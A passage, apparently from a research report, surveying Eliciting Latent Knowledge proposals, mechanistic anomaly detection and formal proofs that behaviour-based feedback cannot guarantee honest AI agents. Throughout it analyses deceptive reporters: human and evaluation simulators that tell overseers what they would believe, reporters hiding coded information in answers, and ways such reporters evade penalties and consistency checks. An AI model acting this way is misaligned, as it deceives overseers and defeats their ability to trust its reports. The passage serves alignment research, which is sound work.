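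This fails for a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will take it. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond will be there *or* that people will think so. If this shortcut saves any time in training, the penalty favours it, and the reporter will then wrongly answer "yes" when the robber steals the diamond.

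Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising a reporter for working with too many predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. If it detects the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, it will produce nonsense with a predictor that uses those variables for something else. A human simulator, by contrast, works with any predictor that outputs a video. If the penalty is the base-2 logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter gives plausible answers, it is 3 for a reporter that works with eight predictors and about 20 for one that works with a million.

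The simulator could avoid this penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsensical answers when attached to any other. The description adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe. Even a predictor with an enormous number of variables can be simple to describe, for example if it applies a few physical laws to a great many atoms, so the simulator can still avoid this penalty in the same cases where the penalties on complexity and time failed.

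### Checking answers against each other

People can also compare a reporter's answers on many inputs. Suppose some feature of the vault's commands, such as reading one memory location repeatedly, tends to corrupt the camera. When the feature is present, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49% and the chance that the vault stops the robber at 1%. People notice the feature but don't know that it matters, and put both chances at 1%.

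The predictor treats tampering and the diamond's being safe as independent, so the direct translator will report that both happen about 0.49% of the time, the product of the two probabilities. The human simulator starts from the video, which shows a safe diamond in about half the cases. A person who sees this video thinks it equally likely that the vault worked or that someone tampered, and either explanation makes the other unnecessary. Averaged over all cases, the simulator gives tampering and the diamond's being safe a probability of about 25% each, but gives both together only about 0.25%, compared with about 6% if they were independent. (Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for both together, which is the probability among cases where the diamond looks safe.) A penalty on such odd negative correlations would favour the direct translator.

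A simulator could adjust its answers to hide the correlation if it could work out where people's forecasts go wrong. Running the whole predictor many times would take a lot of computation, but a model only twice the size of the person's might reveal most of the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the person's model, running this double-sized model repeatedly would take almost no computation by comparison. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might still give the direct translator a large advantage.

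### Would a guarantee prove too much?

Some readers of the 2021 report suspected that no method could come with a guarantee, whatever penalties it used, and tried to show this by working out what would follow if one did. Suppose a method takes a predictor and a set of cases that people can label, and produces a reporter that answers "yes" or "no". The reporter may wrongly answer "no" but never wrongly answers "yes", and it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the labelled set. To make the task fair, the method only has to work when some simple function of the predictor's computation would meet both conditions.

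Developers could then add the new case to the labelled set, train another predictor and apply the method again. A combination of reporters that never wrongly answer "yes" also never wrongly answers "yes", so the labelled set can keep growing without errors. If a suitable predictor exists for every such set, the process can continue until the set includes every case.

This is suspicious because people often have to revise their concepts in unfamiliar cases, and how they revise them depends on what they care about. Suppose a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. All its organs look normal, but it will starve because its body cannot use any food on Earth. If the robot did the same to a diamond, the owner would still say that her diamond was in the vault. A method seems to need to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds to apply both "healthy" and "in the vault" correctly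 in such cases. The labels covered only plain matters of fact, so it is unclear how the method would have learned this.

Critics replied that repeating the method can't create information. If the reporter ends up right about every case, the original labels and the assumption about predictors must already have determined the answer in every case. Defenders of the argument accepted this, but thought the rounds might just be the steps of one long inference from the original labels.

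Even an endless series of extensions might not reach every case. Suppose a classifier decides whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, but is reliable only on easy essays of up to 100,000 characters. In each round, it could learn to ignore one more space at the end of an essay. This would add new cases forever, but the classifier would never learn to judge a difficult essay. Small errors would also accumulate if the guarantee were imperfect. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a false "yes", the chance of getting through a hundred rounds without one would be only 37%.

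Another objection is that the argument is limited to questions with clear answers, so it should leave out cases like the mirrored dog if it is unclear what "healthy" means for such a dog. Without those cases, it is much less surprising that the method could answer everything. If they are included, there was never a good reason to assume that a suitable predictor would exist for every set. I find no reply that avoids this choice, and the argument's proponents say they have no formal impossibility result. In practice, a reporter could also answer "unclear", and a planner could then consider only plans for which the answer is "yes".

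### Proposals sent in after the report

The Alignment Research Center's contest drew 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* announces 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, and describes a counterexample to each main family of proposals. Most of the counterexamples involve a human simulator that is much simpler and faster than the direct translator and could earn whatever the proposal rewards with little added complexity or computation.

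Suppose two situations produce the same video, but the diamond is missing in one. The human simulator gives the same answers in both, so developers might reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers and describing a randomly chosen situation that fits the video.

Random answers are useless to anyone else, so several entrants proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal values. The reporter could then encode information in its choice of words. If developers allow only "yes" and "no", it could still encode information in its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as questions about the far side of the Moon. Developers can leave out irrelevant questions like these, but people also cannot tell from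 the video whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter could use its answer to that question, the most important one, as part of the code.

Another entrant proposed penalising abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. In the example, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then halves the time on each new attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answers barely change from the ninth attempt to the tenth, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". But what counts as a small change depends on how the predictor stores its information. If it stores sentences, adding the word "not" changes what is stored only slightly but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator's answers would also change abruptly.

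Some entrants wanted to train a series of gradually more capable predictors and adjust the reporter a little each time. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates. The approach could fail if a predictor begins to use a second way of forecasting, such as tracking gliders as well as cells. The direct translator would need an entirely new translation for the second method even while that method had little influence, and adding a human simulator for the new part might take a smaller update. The reporter would then be honest about only some of what the predictor knows.

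| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | How another reporter could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | What remains is enough to answer questions but not to reconstruct the video | The compression step simulates a person and keeps only her conclusions |
| Alter the predictor's state until one answer changes, then check the other answers | Honest answers should change together in a sensible way | The reporter treats the alteration as a coded description and simulates a person's answers about it |
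| Let the predictor pass work to an AI that reasons in human concepts | An honest description of events gets useful help | The description includes a fictional computer running whatever calculation the predictor needs |

Other researchers suggested giving people more evidence about the vault. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers extra sensors whose readings the predictor is not asked to forecast. If the AI can guess that the sensors exist, the human simulator can also predict their readings and report what a person would conclude from all the evidence.

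People could also ask an AI to design an experiment that would expose tampering. The experiment might itself tamper with the vault, so they might count only short experiments as evidence. In ARC's illustration, an AI that spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering leaves a state that takes *N* steps to undo. Tampering for 200 steps therefore takes 10 steps to expose, and tampering for 3,100 steps takes 300. Since an experiment could tamper with an untouched vault in 200 steps, the thoroughly compromised vault, which takes 300 steps to expose, would look safer than the untouched one.

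### Explanations in place of reporters

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. The direct translator's answers are consistent in this way because something in the predictor links the two facts, perhaps a large weight between two neurons. The human simulator gives consistent answers because it searches for a story that people would find coherent. Christiano and colleagues had no definition of a "reason" for consistency, and researchers later tried to find one.

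Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) proposes applying the idea directly to the predictor. Developers would collect cases in which nobody has tampered with the camera and find an explanation, π, of why the predictor forecasts a safe diamond in those cases. For a new plan with the same forecast, they would check whether π still explains it. If not, the forecast is a mechanistic anomaly, a familiar output that the network has produced in an unfamiliar way, and the owner can reject the plan.

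The explanations can't simply be proofs, because useful statements about large networks are rarely provable. ARC turned to heuristic arguments, which support a best estimate that further arguments can revise. A central principle is to treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Suppose one neuron is active in 90% of cases when the diamond is in the room at ten minutes, and another does the same for eleven minutes. The first estimate is that both are active 81% of the time. Pointing out a large weight from the first neuron to the second might raise the estimate to nearly 90%. If the second neuron is active on a new input but the first is not, the weight does not explain the second neuron's activity, and the input counts as an anomaly.

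This works only if the explanation is informative. Someone could "explain" a regularity by running the network on many inputs and observing that it holds, but that would not distinguish normal cases from abnormal ones. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, describes heuristic arguments as essentially a way of formalising what a mechanism is, and lists the problem of relating anomalies to bad behaviour as a main topic.

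Anomaly detection would replace the comparison between belief and assertion in the honesty schema. If *P* is a property of the output, such as showing a safe diamond, the requirement becomes

$$\text{for every } x \in R \text{ with } P(f(x)): \quad \pi \text{ accounts for } P(f(x))$$

The formula contains neither a belief function nor an assertion rule, so it applies even to the predictor with the two numbers *a* and *b*. If its forecasts of a safe diamond normally depend on both numbers being positive, the case with *b* = −3 is an anomaly, and nobody has to decide which number is the belief about the diamond. But the owner learns only that the forecast has an unusual cause. A new lamp in the vault might cause an anomaly, and undetected tampering in the trusted cases would count as normal. A network could also satisfy the requirement and still lie about matters for which nobody had written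 an explanation.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since prioritised the explanations over this use of them. It now describes its work as theoretical research on producing formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour, and it lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient in a recent outline of its plan. The plan requires a mathematically defined function that scores how good the model's outputs are, though the function may be too slow to use. Developers who want honesty from this plan will have to express it in that function.

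According to *Heuristic explanations*, Shallow Review's summary of the agenda, the current goal is to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does, with a certificate of that accuracy. Running the network on a sample of inputs can miss rare failures. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director plans to spend six months on techniques for finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and correct misalignment, and calls this "an ambitious bet".

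## Honesty as reporting the best guess of a subjective causal model

Christiano, Cotra and Xu relied on human judgment to decide whether a reporter knew that its answer was wrong. Friedl and colleagues instead define an answer as honest if it reports what is most probable under the agent's own causal influence diagram.

### Two diagrams

Let $\mathcal{M}^*$ be the diagram of the environment as it is, and $\mathcal{M}^A$ the diagram of the environment as the agent takes it to be. A question names a variable *Y*, and the agent's answer *D* gives one of the values that *Y* can take. Write *o* for everything the agent observes before it answers. The answer *y* is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

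$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o)$$

The answer is truthful if *Y* has the value *y*. A policy is honest if every answer it gives is honest, and truthful if it never gives a false answer. An agent here is a rule that assigns a policy to each distributional shift, and it is honest only if all those policies are honest. In the schema at the start of this report, $\mathcal{M}^A$ supplies the belief function, and the range *R* covers every shift in the environment.

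Friedl and colleagues make two assumptions so that these probabilities always exist. The diagrams contain the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch, and the agent is never wrong about what it observes. A referee may draw the wrong conclusion from a raised flag, but he cannot think that the flag is down. The second assumption is stronger for a language model than for a referee. If an agent's input includes a log of a failed test, the agent is assumed to believe that the log records a failure. If it reports that the log records a pass, its report is dishonest, even if a person would blame careless reading.

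### The referees, with numbers

The example of the two football referees, one who trusts his linesman and one who suspects bribery, shows how the definition works. Friedl and colleagues give the linesmen's accuracy. Suppose also that 60% of players are offside in a certain kind of attack, and that both referees know this.

The trusting referee's linesman is right 99% of the time, and the referee's diagram is correct. When the flag goes up, his credence that the player is offside is

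$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.99}{0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01} \approx 0.993$$

The same calculation gives 0.015 when the flag stays down. His honest policy is to follow the flag, and it produces a false call one time in a hundred.

The suspicious referee's linesman is always right, but the referee's causal model has no arrow from the player's position to the linesman's flag. His credence that a player is offside therefore stays at 0.6 whatever the linesman does, so his honest policy under this definition is to call every player offside.

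| | Trusting referee | Suspicious referee |
|---|---|---|
| Linesman's real accuracy | 99% | 100% |
| Credence in offside, flag up | 0.993 | 0.6 |
| Credence in offside, flag down | 0.015 | 0.6 |
| Honest call, flag up | Offside | Offside |
| Honest call, flag down | Onside | Offside |
| Honest calls that are true | 99% | 60% |

If the suspicious referee followed the flag to avoid trouble with the crowd, all his calls would be true, but 40% would be dishonest.

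Friedl and colleagues add an infallible video review that rewards the trusting referee for each correct call. This makes his honest policy his best one, just as the one-point rule for best guesses does. The review would also make the honest policy best for the suspicious referee, who expects to be right more often by calling every player offside.

### What the question asks for

The suspicious referee has a credence of 0.6, so his honest answer depends on what the question means. If someone asks whether there is a call he believes to be right, he could honestly say that he isn't sure. If someone asks for his credence, the honest answer is 0.6. If someone asks for his best guess, it is "offside".

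Questions that ask for an expected value make sense only for quantities that can be averaged. A code reviewer who thinks a program is equally likely to have no bugs or ten bugs has an expected count of five, although she is certain that it doesn't have five.

Friedl and colleagues prefer the best-guess reading because they find plain assertions conceptually clearer than reports of credences and because language models mostly make plain assertions.

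Best guesses can mislead when someone combines them. Suppose a reviewer has a credence of 0.99 that each of 100 programs is correct, and treats their faults as independent. She honestly calls each program correct. But her credence that all of them are correct is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37, so she would honestly answer "no" if asked whether they all are. A supervisor who released all the programs because she called each one correct would be acting on a conclusion she rejects.

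### Where the agent's diagram comes from

Nobody writes $\mathcal{M}^A$ into a trained network, so Friedl and colleagues connect it to something observable using a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). Under this theorem, an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if its regret stays below a small bound δ under every shift in a large enough set of distributional shifts. Regret is the expected utility the agent loses compared with the best policy.

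An example shows why. Suppose a linesman is always right about offside, but the referee thinks he is right only 70% of the time. When 60% of players are offside, the referee follows the flag and is always right, so nobody could tell from these matches that he underrates the linesman. When a shift raises the share to 80%, a lowered flag no longer convinces the referee that a player is onside. He calls every player offside and is wrong about the 20% who are onside.

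More generally, if he thinks the linesman's accuracy is *r*, he overrules a lowered flag whenever the share of offside players is greater than *r*. The worst shifts in that share bring his regret arbitrarily close to 1 − *r*. If his regret never exceeds 0.01, he must therefore think the linesman is at least 99% accurate, which is close to the truth.

Richens and Everitt prove a general version. If the regret is zero, an investigator can reconstruct every arrow and probability among the variables that influence the agent's utility from the agent's policies under the shifts alone. If the regret is small but not zero, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the investigator may miss weak causal links. Conversely, they prove that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out policies with low regret.

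The reconstruction looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the investigator hides the flag from a referee and moves the player onside in a known fraction of cases. If she leaves a fraction *q* of cases alone, the chance of offside is 0.6*q*. The referee switches from "offside" to "onside" when this chance falls to one half, at *q* = 5/6. An investigator who didn't know the 0.6, but knew that the referee scores 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one, could calculate it by dividing one half by 5/6.

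She can find arrows by repeating the procedure with another variable held at different values. In an example by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, the switching points imply that *Y* is 0 with probability 0.7 when *X* is set to 0, and 0.1 when *X* is set to 1. Since the two probabilities differ, there must be an arrow from *X* to *Y*. (They describe the utility as the logical AND of the decision and *Y*, but their figures fit a utility of 1 when the two match.)

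### What the theorem assumes

Richens and Everitt need several conditions.

- The agent makes one decision, which does not change any of the environmental variables on which its utility depends. Labelling a picture meets this condition, but steering a car does not.
- No single policy is best in every version of the environment. Otherwise the agent could do well without learning anything about it.
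- The agent keeps its regret low under every "local" shift, which changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, and under every random mixture of such shifts. Examples are fixing a variable's value, reversing it, or hiding it from the agent.
- The investigator knows the utility function and the list of variables, and the list includes every common cause.
- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions, for example one in which a variable affects how widely the utility varies but never its average.

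The agent also receives a description of each shift. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this unnatural, because real agents have to notice changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt anticipate this objection. They argue that adapting to an announced shift is easier than adapting to an unannounced one, so the harder task requires all the knowledge that the easier one does. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. She knows what has changed, but to treat these patients well from the first day she also has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms.

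This reply protects the theorem but makes it harder to apply. A referee can't adjust his calls if he sees no flag and nobody tells him that offside players have become rare. Few agents without such descriptions would keep their regret low under every shift.

Later work relaxes some of the other conditions. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan cover agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot that moves around an industrial plant. This matters for a code reviewer that can edit files as well as answer questions. As the earlier paper describes it, their method requires an agent that acts optimally under every shift and an investigator who already knows the variables immediately around the decision. It recovers everything except the probabilities of variables that the decision directly influences.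 At the time of that paper, they were still working on agents that fall short of the optimum.

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and three colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can pursue many different goals. The earlier theorem concerns agents that pursue one goal in many different environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to stochastic environments that the agent can only partly observe.

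### When honest answers are true

An honest referee can still report something false, either because he trusts a linesman who is mistaken or because his own causal model is wrong and leads him to distrust a linesman who is right. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide when neither problem arises.

A variable is guessable if, for every observation that can occur, one value of the variable is more probable than any other, and that value is almost certainly the true one. If *Y* is guessable, any agent whose regret stays within a certain bound always has the true value of *Y* as its best guess. For such an agent, the honest policies for questions about *Y* are exactly the truthful ones.

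1. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, each conditional probability in $\mathcal{M}^A$ differs from the corresponding one in $\mathcal{M}^*$ by at most a constant times δ.
2. The probability that *Y* has a certain value and the agent observes *o* is a sum of products of these conditional probabilities. Replace the true factors with the agent's one at a time, and each replacement adds an error proportional to δ. The total error is therefore also proportional to δ.
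3. To get the probability of *Y* given *o*, divide by the probability of *o*. As long as *o* has some chance of occurring, the result differs from the true one by at most *K*δ, where *K* depends on the environment.
4. Since *Y* is guessable, the true value has probability 1 in $\mathcal{M}^*$. In $\mathcal{M}^A$ it has at least 1 − *K*δ, and every other value has at most *K*δ. When *K*δ is less than one half, the true value is the agent's best guess.

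An agent can make correct decisions even when its causal diagram is quite inaccurate. For example, suppose 60% of players are offside and the linesman is always right. A referee who thinks the linesman is more than 60% accurate will follow the flag, so his calls will always be correct, even if he underestimates the linesman's accuracy.

This threshold applies to one environment. When 99.9% of players are offside, a lowered flag is rare, and the referee will believe it only if he thinks the linesman is more than 99.9% accurate. The share of offside players could be even closer to 100%, so unless he thinks the linesman is perfect, there is some shift under which the referee's honest calls are false. The theorem therefore does not imply that an agent within a fixed regret bound is truthful under every shift, which Friedl and colleagues' definition of a truthful agent requires.

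### Observations that settle the answer

Friedl and colleagues prove that a variable is guessable if and only if it is what they call knowable, meaning that every observation that can occur gives one of its values a probability of 1. This holds because if the most probable value is wrong with probability zero overall, it is also wrong with probability zero given any observation that has a positive chance of occurring.

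A linesman who is right 99% or even 99.9999% of the time does not meet this condition. No truthful policy exists, because any policy the referee follows will sometimes make a false call. An honest policy always exists, so the condition is necessary for honest and truthful policies to coincide. A distribution shift can also break the condition, for example if fog reduces a perfect linesman's accuracy to 99%. Likewise, the condition fails if a thief tampers with a camera that had reliably shown whether a diamond is in a vault, unless the agent has other evidence of the tampering.

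The proof still gives a useful result without the condition. Suppose the value that the observations best support is more probable than the next by a margin *m*. If 2*K*δ is less than *m*, the agent's best guess matches that of someone who knew $\mathcal{M}^*$. Its honest answers are then the best anyone could give from those observations, though they will be false whenever the observations are misleading. This result is probably more relevant to a supervisor, since most evidence is fallible.

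Certainty also conflicts with the "almost all" in Richens and Everitt's theorem, which may fail for a set of environments that has probability zero when an environment's probabilities are picked at random. An observation can make an unobserved variable certain only if some probability in the diagram is exactly 0 or 1, and such environments also have probability zero. The theorem could therefore fail for every environment in which an unobserved variable is guessable. The calculation for the perfect linesman suggests that it holds for at least some of these environments, but the theorem would need a new proof to cover them.

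In code review, a program's text and specification together determine whether it is correct, so a reviewer that sees both has all the information it needs. The reviewer may still fail to work out the answer, but Friedl and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that all agents make optimal use of their models. Suppose a reviewer network understands the programming language but has overlooked a bug. Under this assumption, it already assigns probability 1 to "faulty", so its sincere report that the program is correct counts as dishonest.

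An investigator could avoid this verdict by representing the error in the network's diagram as a wrong probability for that program. But the diagram would then need a separate entry for each program the network misjudges, and the investigator could fill in those entries only by finding out what the network believes about each one.

### Which diagram a trained network has

The suspicious referee is an honest agent with a mistaken diagram. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't connect his behaviour to any diagram, because his regret is large. When just over half the players are offside, he still calls all of them offside and gets nearly half the calls wrong. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't apply to a trained network that does badly under some shifts.

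If an agent acts optimally according to a mistaken causal diagram, an investigator who watched it under many announced shifts might still be able to recover that diagram, though not the true one. This requires decisions that are optimal under some diagram, and a network's decisions may not be. For example, if a network answers "yes" both when asked whether a program is correct and when asked whether it is faulty, no credence makes both answers its best guess.

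The investigator also has to know the agent's objective. Suppose she assumes that a network reviewing code has the objective of answering correctly, and looks for a causal diagram in which its answers are optimal. In any such diagram, each answer is the most probable value given what the network observed, so each answer is honest by definition. If the network instead gives whatever answer its supervisor would approve, she will find a diagram in which the variable she labels "the program is correct" behaves like the supervisor's opinion. The resulting belief function is circular because it repeats whatever the network asserts.

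Watching the network's other decisions would help, such as how long it spends debugging a program it has called correct. But to infer its beliefs from those decisions, she would need to know what the network gains from them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that Richens and Everitt take the utility function as given, and their own impossibility results rely on the fact that training may not determine that function.

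It is also unclear whether a reconstructed diagram counts as the agent's beliefs. Richens and Everitt claim that a robust agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who has the policy can answer every question they could answer with the model. The Alignment Forum post objects that this doesn't make the policy a "world model", since the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a causal model internally. The post compares the result to a well-known theorem about betting, in which an observer can reconstruct a utility function from a gambler's consistent bets, though the gambler need not calculate with it.

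This objection has little force on a dispositional account of belief, where believing something is just having the right pattern of behaviour. On a representational account, the theorem leaves out what matters most, the internal state. Richens and Everitt do cite evidence of such a state in a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to match. That finding concerns one network and one game, and researchers got it by examining the network's activations, not by measuring its regret.

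The shared variables are less of a problem on the behavioural reading. As the Alignment Forum post points out, the investigator chooses the variables, and the reconstruction gives the causal relationships among them that the agent's behaviour implies. She could therefore reconstruct a belief about the diamond even for a predictor with no internal variable for diamonds, if its decisions responded almost optimally to shifts in the diamond's position. If they didn't, she would still need to know what an honest answer would be about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model, a question Friedl and colleagues leave open.

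## A proof that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty

Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about how rewarding true answers fails as a way to train honesty. They call this the naive approach, and it is based on the idea that a capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true. One theorem concerns a judge who makes predictable mistakes during training, and the other a judge who makes none.

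### What the developers control

In this formalism, developers can observe some of the variables in the agent's environment and train the agent on some of the distributions it might meet. A training strategy consists of an objective, a sampling procedure and an algorithm. The objective is the reward, which may depend only on variables that the developers observe. The sampling procedure picks policies and distributions to run them on, and records the developers' observations and the agent's reward. The algorithm takes an initial agent and these records and returns a trained agent.

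When developers can't observe the truth, the reward has to depend on an evaluator's judgment of it. Friedl and colleagues therefore add a node *E* to the causal influence diagram for the evaluator, which can be a person or a program. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, a generalization of the human simulator to judges that may not be human. They also assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and errs only when it sees too little, which they admit is overly optimistic.

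### An evaluator with predictable blind spots

Suppose an engineer labels programs to train a code reviewer, and she approves 90% of the programs that fail when two requests arrive at once. A network that recognises this bug gets an expected reward of 0.9 for answering "correct" and 0.1 for "faulty", so its best policy is to repeat her mistake. If she instead mislabelled 10% of programs at random, answering "faulty" on a faulty program would have an expected reward of 0.9, and the honest answer would still be best.

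Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistakes learnable if, given what the agent observes in some training distribution, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. This is stricter than the word suggests. If an engineer missed 40% of a certain kind of bug, the weakness would be predictable but not learnable in this sense, because the engineer would usually catch the bug. A network that recognised the bug would still get more reward on average by reporting it.

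In the weather-reporter example, the agent learns that its station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If the developers check its answers against another station, it does best by inferring the wind from its other instruments, but if they checked them against the jammed gauge, it would do best by answering "no wind" even in a gale.

The theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. The proof first shows that an optimal agent gives the evaluator's most probable verdict, because this maximizes its reward. It then shows that the agent knows this verdict is probably wrong, so the agent is not reporting its best guess.

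The first step follows directly from the reward, but the second is a claim about the agent's beliefs. To justify it, the proof cites the theorem that a sufficiently capable agent's best guesses are always correct. That theorem applies only to guessable variables, whose values are certain given the agent's observations. The theorem about learnable mistakes does not include this condition, so the proof as written applies to only some of the cases the theorem covers.

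The argument doesn't require certainty, only that the agent and the true model agree on which value is most probable. Suppose a network rightly has a credence of 0.8 that a program is faulty, and the engineer approves 70% of such programs. The network's best guess is "faulty", but the answer that does best under the engineer's feedback is "correct", so the network is dishonest even though it isn't sure.

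Two other gaps are harder to close. The formal theorem assumes only that the agent is optimal on a training distribution, whereas Richens and Everitt's result about learning a correct causal model requires good performance under a large set of distribution shifts. A network trained on the engineer's labels might come to believe that programs with the simultaneous-request bug are correct. It would earn the maximum reward, and its false reports would be honest because it believed them.

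Richens and Everitt's result for optimal agents also covers only variables that influence the utility. If the engineer judges programs by reading them and never runs them, her verdict depends on the text and not on whether the program works. The network could then predict her verdicts perfectly under every shift and still be wrong about which programs work. The theorem shows that a capable agent will repeat the evaluator's learnable mistakes, so the supervisor would get the same false reports whether or not the agent knows they are false. Showing that the agent does know requires an additional assumption about what it has learned.

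### Two goals that training cannot tell apart

Now suppose the engineer labels every training program correctly. In the main example from Friedl and colleagues, an agent learns from such labels to predict whether code is correct, and is later given adversarial programs whose failures are too subtle for the engineer to detect. The table below illustrates this with six programs, all of which the honest agent understands.

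| Program | Fact | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: converts miles to kilometres | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Training: sorts a list but drops the last item | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Training: counts down and never stops | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Training: finds the longest word in a file | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
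| Later: pays a bill twice if two requests arrive at once | Faulty | Correct | Faulty | Correct |
| Later: computes a square root by an odd trick that works | Correct | Faulty | Correct | Faulty |

The two agents receive the same reward in training, whether the developers think of it as a reward for telling the truth or for agreeing with the engineer.

| Points earned | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
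|---|---|---|
| Training, paid for the truth | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Training, paid for agreement | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Later, paid for the truth | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Later, paid for agreement | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Let *U* be the objective that pays for the most probable truth, given what the agent observes, and *Ũ* the one that pays for agreement with the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution σ in the set *S*:

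$$\text{for every } \sigma \in S: \quad \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]$$

If the evaluator is always right in training, the environment is ambiguous between *U* and *Ũ*. The proof considers an agent that has a correct model of the world and aims to agree with the evaluator under every distribution. In training, its policy is also optimal for *U*, so it earns the maximum reward. If the evaluator errs under some distribution outside training, the agent repeats the error, even though its model of the world is correct.

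Whether training could produce this agent depends on the theorem's remaining condition, indifference. A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, its algorithm may output either of them. For example, a strategy that trains until an agent reaches some level of capability is not indifferent between an agent that has reached that level and one that hasn't. The theorem states that if the strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

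This proof gives the simulator a correct model of the world from the start, so it doesn't need the guessing condition. It doesn't spell out why the simulator does very badly by the standard of *U* on some distribution, as the definitions require. If the engineer misjudges only one later program in a million, the simulator does only slightly worse. But the possible shifts include always asking the agent about the program she misjudges, and then the simulator is wrong every time.

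The theorem is a special case of a lemma about goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The CoinRun network that ran past the coin is an example because, during training, the same policies were optimal for reaching the end of the level and for collecting the coin.

### What the indifference condition does

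In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues state that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The abstract omits the indifference condition, without which the claim is false. Suppose developers start with an honest, capable agent and use an algorithm that changes an agent only when it loses reward. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the algorithm will return the honest agent unchanged. The developers are then certain to get an honest agent using feedback on behaviour alone, though this doesn't help developers who don't already have one.

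The theorem follows almost immediately from the condition. If an honest agent and a dishonest agent earn the same reward, and the developers can't rule out that training will produce either, they can't rule out the dishonest one. The theorem's main contribution is to prove that a dishonest agent with a perfect training record exists whenever the evaluator has a blind spot outside training. Every human evaluator has some blind spot, so using a better engineer as the evaluator reduces the number of programs on which the agents differ, but the theorem still applies.

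Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, not by what the algorithm tends to do. A strategy that always produced honest agents would still count as indifferent if nobody had reason to think it did. The theorem shows only that training may produce the simulator, and the probability of that could be one in a billion or close to one. The theorem applies unless developers have a reason to think that training favours the honest agent over others with the same reward.

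Both agents give the same answers on the training distributions, so the simulator would pose little risk if the network never encountered anything else, but a supervisor usually can't guarantee that.

### Hoping that training prefers honesty

Training tends to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, and this inductive bias could favour the honest agent. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) reviews evidence that networks learn simple functions before complicated ones. If "report what is true" is a simpler rule than "report what this engineer would conclude", training might find it first, even from imperfect labels.

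The best evidence they cite comes from experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation by Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models corrected some of the weaker models' errors. They did so more reliably when they had first had unsupervised training related to the task, which suggests that it helps if the right concept is already prominent in the model.

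This effect is consistent with the theorem that every capable agent copies learnable mistakes, because the theorem concerns agents that earn the maximum reward. A student that corrects its teacher earns less than it could by the teacher's standard. Developers who rely on this effect therefore need training to stop short of the optimum, and further training could make the student less honest.

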